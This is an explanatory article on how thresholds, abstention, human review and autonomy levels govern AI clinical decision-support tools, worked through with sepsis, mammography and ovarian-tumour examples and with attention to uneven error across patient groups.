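# Safety guardrails for AI in medical decision support: thresholds, human review and uneven error across patient groups

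## What do these systems decide, and what are the guardrails?

Clinical decision support is software that takes information about a patient and returns output meant to inform their care, such as a warning, a probability or a paragraph of advice. Older tools follow rules that doctors and programmers wrote. Most newer ones learn from past records or images, or apply a general-purpose language model to medicine, and nobody can list in advance the cases they will get wrong. Hospitals and developers therefore set limits, called guardrails, on what may follow from a tool's output.

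These tools sort patients, which affects who gets further review and how soon, but few of them make final decisions.

### Three kinds of tool

Some tools compute a risk score from the health record. The Epic Sepsis Model, for instance, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives the vendor's count of 731 hospitals using the current version. Other scores serve a single decision. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery, which helps a surgeon choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its running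 example.

Image-reading software can help decide how many radiologists examine a scan. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, software named Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scoring 8 or more and flagged the top 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall the flagged women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A radiologist still read every image and made every decision to recall. The triage rule cut the number of readings to 46,345, against 83,231 in a control group of almost the same size. The full results, in *Interval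 cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), showed that radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Language models read and write free text, so they can comment on a whole consultation. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which runs in the background at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In one case from NPR's *This AI tool promises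 a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a yellow alert about a raised heart rate led a clinician to listen to the chest of a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

It is less clear whether such catches improve patients' health. Independent physicians who rated the records for Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients treated with the tool and 2.0% of those treated without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Other language models talk to patients directly and suggest how soon they should see a doctor.

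### From an output to an action

Someone has to choose a tool's *action threshold*, the score at or above which it raises an alert or recommends an action. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is to consider advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is 10% or higher. Transpara's scores instead show how suspicious a mammogram is relative to others. Its developers scaled them so that about a tenth of all examinations receives each score, so a score of 10 marks the most suspicious tenth of mammograms, not a 10% probability of cancer.

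Penda sets AI Consult's alert threshold through the wording of its instructions to the language model and through worked examples of red, yellow and green cases, rather than with a number. Staff added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. In testing, gaps in the patient's history set off red alerts far too often for the way the clinics worked, so staff relaxed the instructions. This kind of threshold is easy to change, but nobody can tell from the new wording how many patients it will flag.

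*Abstention* is a different limit, in which the tool withholds an answer that would be unreliable. If a clinician then decides the case, the abstention is called a *deferral*. The tool's *coverage* is the share of cases it does answer. A *refusal* is when a chatbot declines to give medical advice that a user asked for. Abstention also means that the tool misses some patients. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis score during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of all sepsis cases because they arose in that window. Unless the display distinguishes "no reliable score" from "low score", a clinician may take a missing score to mean that the patient is at low risk.

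In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025) propose that a tool should act alone on cases that meet set criteria and only support the clinician on the rest.

In *human review*, a person with authority to overrule the tool examines its output before it takes effect. The effect of an alert therefore depends largely on how that person responds. An expert panel in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Of the 1,000 pieces, clinicians had followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all.

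*Suspension* takes the whole tool out of use. When a tool abstains, it withholds a score from one patient, perhaps because of a blurred scan or a missing test, and scores the next patient as usual. Hospitals suspend a tool because of a pattern across many patients. If a laboratory changes its equipment and every result shifts slightly, for example, all the scores may be wrong even though no single record looks odd. Detecting this takes routine monitoring. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a children's hospital in Toronto where software runs every night to compare the past month's data and predictions with those from the model's development. A suspended tool can still calculate scores. When the hospitals in the sepsis study moved to the new version of the model, they kept the old one scoring patients in the background without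 triggering alerts.

### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital runs a risk score on 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have the condition, and that at the chosen threshold the results are these:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 582 | 762 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,118 | 9,238 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of the population that has the condition, here 300 in 10,000, or 3%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 9,118 of 9,700, or 94%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 180 of 762, or about 24%. These figures are close to those Wong and colleagues measured at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where sepsis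 occurred in 3.5% of hospital stays and the tool had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 94% and a positive predictive value of 25%.

About three in four flags are false alarms, even though the tool correctly clears 94% of healthy patients, because few patients have the condition. The tool wrongly flags 6% of the 9,700 healthy patients (582 people) and correctly flags 60% of the 300 who have the condition (180 people). If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 600 true flags and 540 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 53%. A tool can therefore produce a very different mix of true and false alerts at a hospital where the condition is more or less common, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is also a poor guide when a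 condition is rare. It is 93% in the table, but a tool that never flagged anyone would reach 97%.

The table counts each patient once. When a score updates every few minutes, an evaluator can instead count every prediction, which can make the results look much worse. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, one such model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay and about 4% per prediction.

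All of these measures depend only on whether a patient was flagged, not on the score itself. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, so about 20% of patients scored 20% should have the condition. In the example, the predicted risks of all 10,000 patients should add up to about 300, and those of the 762 flagged patients should average about 24%. If they averaged 48% instead, the table would look the same, but the tool would be predicting about 366 cases in a group that contains 180, and a doctor who took the scores at face value would treat too many people.

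*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the measure developers most often advertise. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 300 patients with the condition and the 9,700 without it form 2.91 million such pairs, but the table shows the order of only some of them. The 180 sick patients above the threshold all outscore the 9,118 healthy patients below it, which makes at least 56.4% of pairs correct. The 120 sick patients below the threshold all score lower than the 582 healthy patients above it, which makes at least 2.4% of pairs wrong. The order within the remaining pairs is unknown, so the AUROC could lie anywhere between 0.564 and 0.976.

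A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC of 0.91 unchanged. Yet a woman who was almost certain to have cancer would then score below 1%, under the usual 10% threshold, and could be steered away from the surgery she needs. Even when the probabilities are sound, a single AUROC covers every threshold the hospital might pick. Yan and colleagues show this with a hypothetical model that they use to help clinical teams choose a threshold. At 0.586, the model raises 72 alerts in ten months and finds 39 of 205 cases, and more than half of the alerts are correct. At 0.192, it raises 494 alerts and finds 154 cases, but fewer than a third of the alerts are correct. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so it can't show which is better.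 That depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many alerts the staff can answer.

### Degrees of autonomy

In all the examples so far, a clinician makes the final decision about the patient. That is changing as tools begin to prepare orders, write to patients and start multistep tasks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale of five levels. The infection examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the article.

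| Level | Name | Example: a suspected infection | Who authorises the action in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows test results beside the guideline | The clinician, who decides and acts |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends an antibiotic | The clinician, who decides and acts |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts the order, ready to send | The clinician, before the order goes out |
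| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Places the order within fixed limits | No one at the time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Starts, adjusts and stops treatment over days | No one at the time |

Up to level A2, a person must give explicit and informed approval to each action before it takes effect. From A3, people approve the limits in advance and the tool acts within them. The levels depend on what the tool is permitted to do, not on its skill. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* describes a similar scale, in which a highly capable system can have little delegated authority so long as a clinician must approve what it does.

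Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action, not to a whole product, and the Swedish mammography software suggests why. When it marks a suspicious spot, it is giving advice (level A1), because a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. But its score also determined whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram, and nobody approved that choice case by case. By the definitions above, this looks like a delegated action (level A3), even though most people would call the product an assistant. Others might classify it differently, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether assessors agree on the levels. They also do not assume that systems should move up the scale, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

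Changing the threshold changes both the reviewer's workload and how errors are spread across patient groups. Lowering it in the worked example would flag some of the 120 missed patients, but it would also add to the 762 flagged cases, leaving the same staff less time for each. If the system underestimates one patient group's risk, a common threshold misses more of that group's sick patients. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can dismiss false alarms but can't catch those missed patients, and lowering the threshold enough to flag them would also create more false alarms to review.

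## How is the threshold for an alert or a treatment chosen?

Whoever sets an action threshold must decide how many false alarms to accept for each case found. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer expressed that judgement as a formula in 1975. Hospitals and researchers often use simpler rules instead, and so make the same judgement without stating it.

### Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

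Suppose that a patient has a condition with probability p. Acting does the patient some good, B, if the condition is present, and some harm, H, if it is absent. Both compare acting with doing nothing, in the same unit. On average, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The threshold t is the probability at which the two sides are equal, so t × B = (1 − t) × H, which gives

t = H / (H + B)

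If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, B is 9H and t is 1/10, so the doctor should act on any risk above 10%. A hospital with this threshold accepts nine false alarms for each true alarm among patients who score exactly 10%. The ratio is usually better across all flagged patients, because most of them score above 10%.

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) derives the threshold from four costs, one for each combination of treating or not treating a sick or a healthy patient. B is the cost of leaving a sick patient untreated minus the cost of treating one, since treated patients can also do badly. H is the cost of treating a healthy patient minus the cost of leaving one untreated.

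*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) puts numbers on these harms for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. It sets the share of women who would die or suffer severe illness at 95% with an undetected cancer, 15% with a detected one, 5% after needless surgery and 0% when doctors rightly leave a benign tumour alone. B is therefore 80 (95 − 15), H is 5 (5 − 0), and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. In the paper's data, a 6% threshold detected 98% of cancers and correctly classified 61% of benign tumours as benign, compared with 97% and 70% at the more usual 10% threshold.

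Experts disagree far more than those two thresholds suggest about how to weigh the harm of needless surgery against the benefit of treating a cancer properly. Van Calster and colleagues describe consultations with clinicians from different countries in which the reasonable thresholds for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 needless operations to treat one cancer properly, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

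The threshold also depends on what the doctor will do. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Its benefit equals its harm for a patient whose risk is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. For a drug that cut the risk by a fifth, the two would be equal at 5%. A hospital that uses one score both to send a nurse to the bedside and to start antibiotics therefore needs two thresholds. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives a pair of thresholds, with further testing for patients whose risk falls between them.

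Nixon and colleagues think few doctors use the formula because it requires them to put a number on every downside in advance. They propose working backwards from the patient's risk. Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Since 0.94/0.06 is about 16, antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it would not be, in line with current guidelines. This method works well for one doctor treating one patient, but software that scores thousands of patients needs a threshold set in advance.

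### Net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used the same reasoning to judge a whole tool. They defined its *net benefit* in a group of n patients as

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which equals H/B. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one true positive. Suppose that the counts in the worked example of the previous section arise at a 10% cut-off:

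| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | 180 | 582 | 0.0180 − 0.0582/9 = 0.0115 |
| Flag everyone | 300 | 9,700 | 0.0300 − 0.9700/9 = −0.0778 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.0115 is equivalent to finding 115 of the 300 sick patients with no false alarms. Flagging everyone is far worse than flagging no one, because 9,700 false alarms outweigh 300 found cases even when each found case counts as much as nine false alarms.

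The ranking depends on that weight, the number of false alarms a found case is worth. The tool finds 180 cases and raises 582 false alarms, so flagging no one would be better if a found case were worth fewer than 3.2 false alarms. Flagging everyone would find another 120 cases but raise 9,118 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a found case is worth more than 76 false alarms. Between those limits the tool is better than both alternatives, and clinicians may find it easier to agree that the right weight lies between 3.2 and 76 than that it is exactly nine.

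A decision curve shows this comparison across a range of thresholds, with the flagged group recalculated for each. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical model that predicts aggressive prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker, whom urologists would otherwise routinely biopsy. The model has a higher net benefit than biopsying every man, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. A man with a threshold that low is so worried about missing a cancer that he might as well have the biopsy without using the model. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

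Net benefit can overstate a tool's value because it counts every sick patient the tool flags as a benefit, even if the clinician ignores the alert or the alert comes too late to help. It also leaves out the work of running the tool, although Vickers and colleagues describe how to subtract a penalty for that.

### Why miscalibration spoils the rule

The formula for t assumes that a score of 10% means a risk of 10%. If a tool reports double the true risk, patients who score 10% have a true risk of 5%, and the hospital accepts 19 false alarms per case at the threshold, not the nine it had agreed to. If the tool reports half the true risk, patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20% fall below the threshold and don't receive care that the hospital meant to give them.

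A hospital may know that a tool's risk predictions are somewhat miscalibrated but not whether they are too high or too low. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a patient with a predicted risk of 4% when the threshold for treatment is 5%. That threshold implies that the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one. Withholding treatment could therefore do serious harm if the prediction is too low, while treating would do only a little harm if it is too high. Rothblum and Yona derive a threshold that minimises the worst possible loss for a given size of error. It differs from the usual threshold when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, and in data on brain injuries it sometimes led to better decisions. A hospital with enough local data can address the miscalibration more directly by recalibrating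 the scores.

Some scores are not probabilities. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that the Epic Sepsis Model's score, for example, is not an absolute risk. A hospital can't compare that score with H/(H + B) until it has counted how often its own patients with each score turn out to have sepsis.

### The rules people use instead

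Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises *Youden's index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the worked example the index is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1, or 0.54. The index gives the two rates equal weight, but one percentage point of sensitivity in that example is 3 patients, while one percentage point of specificity is 97. Maximising the index there means treating one missed patient as equivalent to about 32 false alarms.

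*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing a threshold with Youden's index means treating one missed case as equal to (1 − P)/P false alarms, where P is the prevalence. A missed case therefore counts as much as three false alarms when a quarter of patients have the condition, but only a third of one when three quarters have it. For a calibrated model, the best threshold by this index equals the prevalence. Smits objects that an oncologist would hardly care less about a missed lung cancer in a man than in a woman just because more men have the disease. He accepts the index for some screening of rare diseases, where a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor. Using it for decisions about ovarian surgery could do real damage. The prevalence of cancer in the data of Wynants and colleagues was 41%, and a threshold of 41% would find 83% of cancers, compared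 with 97% at the usual 10%.

A second approach is to fix the sensitivity, for example by requiring a tool to find at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for this in decision theory, because the same target can require very different thresholds depending on the specificity and the prevalence. The rule limits the share of sick patients the tool misses but not the number of false alarms. In a hospital where the tool works badly, staff would have to handle many more of them to reach the same target.

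Hospitals can also set the threshold so that the number of alerts matches what their staff can handle, because an alert that nobody has time to answer helps no one. Wynants and colleagues add that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it. But the weight given to a missed patient then depends on the staffing budget. A ward that loses half its nurses might halve its alerts, even though the patients it stops flagging are just as ill as before.

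Finally, a hospital can accept the threshold the vendor recommends. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at Epic's recommended threshold of 6, in 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Counting sepsis at any time during the hospital stay raised those figures to 41.5% and 31.4%. However, in half of the patients with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

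Epic had developed that version with a different definition of sepsis, and the Houston patients, 59% of them Hispanic and 26% Black, probably differed from those in its development data. The threshold of 6 was chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms for other patients and under another definition. For the second version, Epic suggests a score of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system.

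### Putting the options to a clinical team

PREDICT, the programme at the Toronto children's hospital that Yan and colleagues describe, lets clinicians choose among several thresholds. Its hypothetical example has a third option besides the two in the previous section. The last column is the number of alerts minus the cases found:

| How the threshold was set | Threshold | Alerts in ten months | Cases found, of 205 | False alarms |
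|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two alerts per case | 0.586 | 72 | 39 | 33 |
| Youden's index | 0.192 | 494 | 154 | 340 |
| About three alerts per case | 0.182 | 520 | 162 | 358 |

Yan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the risk of death and prompts a consultation with palliative care specialists. If specialists are scarce, the team might choose the highest threshold, which produces about 7 alerts a month but misses most cases. If the patient's own doctors checked each alert first and called a specialist only when the patient seemed to need one, the team could choose a lower threshold, with about 49 alerts a month, but those doctors would have more work. Before the tool goes live, the team runs it without showing clinicians its predictions and uses the results to decide whether it performs well enough.

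The table would be even more useful if it showed how many false alarms come with each extra patient found. Lowering the threshold from 0.586 to 0.192 finds 115 more patients and adds 307 false alarms, or 2.7 for each extra patient. The team can then decide whether that increase is acceptable. If the scores are calibrated, choosing a threshold of 0.586 implies that a needless consultation is 1.4 times as bad as a missed patient. Few doctors would defend that view, but they might still choose 0.586 because they have too few specialists. It would help the hospital to know that this was the reason.

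Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction*, offer a similar choice. Their model estimates which women will receive an HIV diagnosis within a year, so that clinicians can discuss preventive drugs with them. It had an AUROC of 0.89 in data from the southeastern United States. For a clinic with 1,000 patients, they compare flagging the top 5% of risks with flagging the top 20%:

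| Share flagged | Women to counsel | True alarms | False alarms | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 18 | 32 | 24 |
| 20% | 200 | 34 | 166 | 7 |

The lower threshold identifies 16 more women but adds 134 false alarms, about eight for each additional woman identified. A false alarm here leads to a conversation about prevention, which takes time and could make a patient feel judged but is much less harmful than needless surgery. Eight such conversations seem worthwhile for a chance to prevent an HIV infection.

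A real clinic would see a much higher proportion of false alarms, however. Women with a new diagnosis made up 4.2% of the study's sample, and Liu and colleagues warn that this is more than in the general population, so the model's probabilities are too high. If one woman in 1,000 received a diagnosis each year, the lower threshold, with its sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 82%, would produce more than 200 false alarms for each true one. The 20% option is roughly the point with the best Youden's index, at a predicted risk of 3%, but a clinic that copied that cut-off would not know the true risk it represented.

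### The same score in four health systems

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows how much the meaning of a threshold can vary in practice. The first version, released in 2018, was a regression model whose inputs included antibiotics, so it drew partly on treatment that doctors had already begun. The 2022 version combines many decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 encounters (3.3%), and the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

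To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues looked for the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each. The last column follows from the positive predictive values:

| Health system | Score giving 60% sensitivity | AUROC | Sepsis rate | Specificity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 6.7 |
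| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 4.0 |

If all four sites had set the threshold at 30, the model would have caught less than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and Oregon and more than 60% at Emory and MetroHealth. If they had instead chosen thresholds to reach the same sensitivity, Michigan's staff would have faced more than twice as many false alarms for each true one as Oregon's. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the most trustworthy alerts, because sepsis was so rare there that four in five alerts were false.

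Differences between patients explain part of this variation. The model seems better at detecting infections that begin before patients reach hospital than those that develop during a stay, which are often more complex. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. The local adjustment may also have changed the scale of the scores, so a score of 30 may be calculated differently at different hospitals. The study can't separate these causes because no site ran the unadjusted model.

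The new version was better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity. Wong and colleagues checked whether the new version merely detects sepsis that clinicians have already noticed. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

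The study could overstate the model's accuracy. It counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders, which would make some alerts look correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version came into use, so this effect was probably small. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

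Even so, the alerts create a lot of work. The score updates so often that one patient can cross the threshold many times. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within the 12 hours before sepsis. If alerts followed by sepsis at any later point in the stay also counted, the figure would fall to 4 to 8, which may be acceptable for a mild response such as adding the patient to a watch list.

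Many hospitals therefore silence further alerts for a time after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. Silencing can also suppress correct alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* tested the unadjusted model in three Boston-area hospitals, judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm soon after admission, which suppresses the alert they need. If a hospital tests a threshold without its silencing rule, the results may not match the system's performance in use.

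Wong and colleagues also audited the model for fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed these baseline rates. They found no major departure from this pattern to suggest that the model itself was better or worse for any group. This is reassuring, but the audit compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROC, which don't measure the share of each group's sepsis cases that the model misses at a given threshold.

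In the Boston study, at Epic's suggested score of 25, the share of sepsis cases the model caught was fairly similar for White, Black and Asian patients (63%, 60% and 59%) and for men and women (65% and 59%). It differed much more by age, at 67% in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases. The model also wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients who did not develop sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the young patients with sepsis but add to the false alarms among older patients, who already have by far the most.

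## When should a system withhold its answer and pass the case to a clinician?

A tool with a single threshold gives an answer for every patient, including those whose scores are close to the threshold. With two thresholds, a tool can clear low-risk patients, act on high-risk ones and pass those in between to a clinician. Where to set the two thresholds depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how much time and money a review takes and how often the reviewer is wrong.

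### Chow's rule

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces research on abstention to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, which assigned a penalty to declining to answer. Under Chow's rule, a machine should withhold its answer when the expected penalty for error exceeds the penalty for a review. Suppose that every mistake carries a penalty of 1, a review carries a penalty of r, and the machine's best answer is right with probability q. The expected penalty for answering is then 1 − q, so the machine should abstain when 1 − q is greater than r. If the penalty for a review is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

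In medicine the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose that a miss costs 20, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient who has the condition with probability p, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear the patient | 20 × p |
| Act | 1 − p |
| Ask a person to review | 0.5 |

The tool should clear patients whose risk, p, is below 2.5%, because the expected loss from clearing them, 20 × p, is then less than the 0.5 assigned to a review. It should act on patients whose risk is above 50%, because the expected loss from acting, 1 − p, is then also below 0.5. It should send everyone else to a clinician.

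Without a reviewer, the formula in the previous section would give a single threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. Most of the review band lies above it. A patient with a 10% risk is probably healthy, but a tool working alone would still have to act, with an expected loss of 0.9. A reviewer who can tell that the patient is healthy prevents needless treatment.

The lower limit is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss cost 200 instead of 20, the tool could clear only patients whose risk was below 0.25%, and a hospital that regarded any miss as intolerable could not let it clear anyone. If a review cost more than 0.95, it would never be the lowest-cost option, so there would be no band. Both limits, like a single threshold, depend on calibrated scores.

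### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has always been right. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of the sick patients and wrongly treats a share f of the healthy ones. A review then costs

0.5 + 20 × m × p + f × (1 − p)

Comparing this with the costs of clearing and acting gives new limits:

| Reviewer's error rate (m and f) | Clear below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
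| 0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 25% | No review band | No review band |

The upper limit of the review band falls fastest because missing a sick patient carries such a large loss. For a patient with a 30% risk, the expected loss is 0.7 from acting at once and 0.5 from a perfect review. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the expected loss from review rises to 1.17, mostly because the reviewer might send a sick patient home. At an error rate of about 24%, the band disappears and the best policy is to return to a single threshold of 4.8%.

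Miss rates of that size do occur. In the control group of MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, pairs of radiologists working without software missed about 26% of cancers. But they wrongly recalled very few healthy women, so a reviewer with those error rates would still be useful for risks between about 3.5% and 8%. The calculation favors the reviewer by assuming equal reliability at every level of risk, when cases that are hard for a tool are often hard for people too.

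### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Developers who can't agree on costs can still show how much accuracy a tool gains by answering fewer cases. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among the answered cases against coverage. Suppose that a tool makes 65 errors in 1,000 cases and that its developer ranks the answers by confidence:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
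| All 1,000 | 100% | 65 | 6.5% |
| The 800 most confident | 80% | 25 | 3.1% |
| The 500 most confident | 50% | 10 | 2.0% |

Withholding the 200 least confident answers halves the error rate, but it also sends clinicians 160 cases that the tool had answered correctly. The curve combines all patients, so it can hide that abstention sometimes widens the differences in error between patient groups.

Withholding low-confidence answers helps only if a tool's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Doku proves that accuracy on the cases a tool answers never falls as it becomes more selective if, and only if, no confidence band is more accurate than all the higher-confidence answers combined. If 8 of the 10 errors in the last row were among the tool's 100 most confident answers, cutting coverage from 50% to 10% would raise the error rate from 2% to 8%.

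Doku tested this on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records. When the uncertainty came from missing data, such as a user having few past ratings, accuracy rose almost steadily as the system answered less. When it came from change over time, confidence based on the number of past observations violated the condition as often as abstaining at random did. Disagreement among several models was a better signal but did not solve the problem. Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine, but the same problem could occur in a hospital that changes how it treats sepsis, where thousands of old records could lead a tool to assign high confidence to predictions based on the old treatment.

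Another option is to train a second model to recognise exceptional cases and withhold the system's answer on those. On film ratings, the AUROC of Doku's exception detectors fell from 0.71 in training to about 0.62 on new data. Zhu (2026) argues in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, a perspective article without an experiment, that a tool does not necessarily get unusual cases wrong. A tool that defers every unusual-looking case will therefore interrupt clinicians over odd but easy scans and let through confident errors on familiar-looking ones.

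A hospital can also add a separate monitor to a tool it has bought. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes one called EMM, which researchers used to check a commercial model and an open-source model on more than 2,900 CT scans. In 4% of cases, EMM failed to detect that the model's output was wrong. Tools that write free text need other methods, because a paragraph of advice does not come with a single probability.

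### Taking the clinician's strengths into account

A rule based on the tool's confidence ignores how well the clinician would do on the same case. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of reading one scan correctly, where the radiologist has a 95% chance, and a 70% chance on another, where the radiologist has a 60% chance. A rule that defers anything below 75% sends the second scan to the radiologist, who is more likely than the tool to misread it, and leaves the first with the tool, even though the radiologist is much better at reading it.

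*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that model both the system's likely errors and the clinician's. Doku credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with presenting deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and machines, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a way to train the predictor and the deferral rule together. Training them together lets developers fit the predictor mainly to cases that clinicians find difficult. However, developers need clinicians' own decisions on a large set of cases as well as the true diagnoses, and a rule fitted to one department's radiologists may work poorly for another's.

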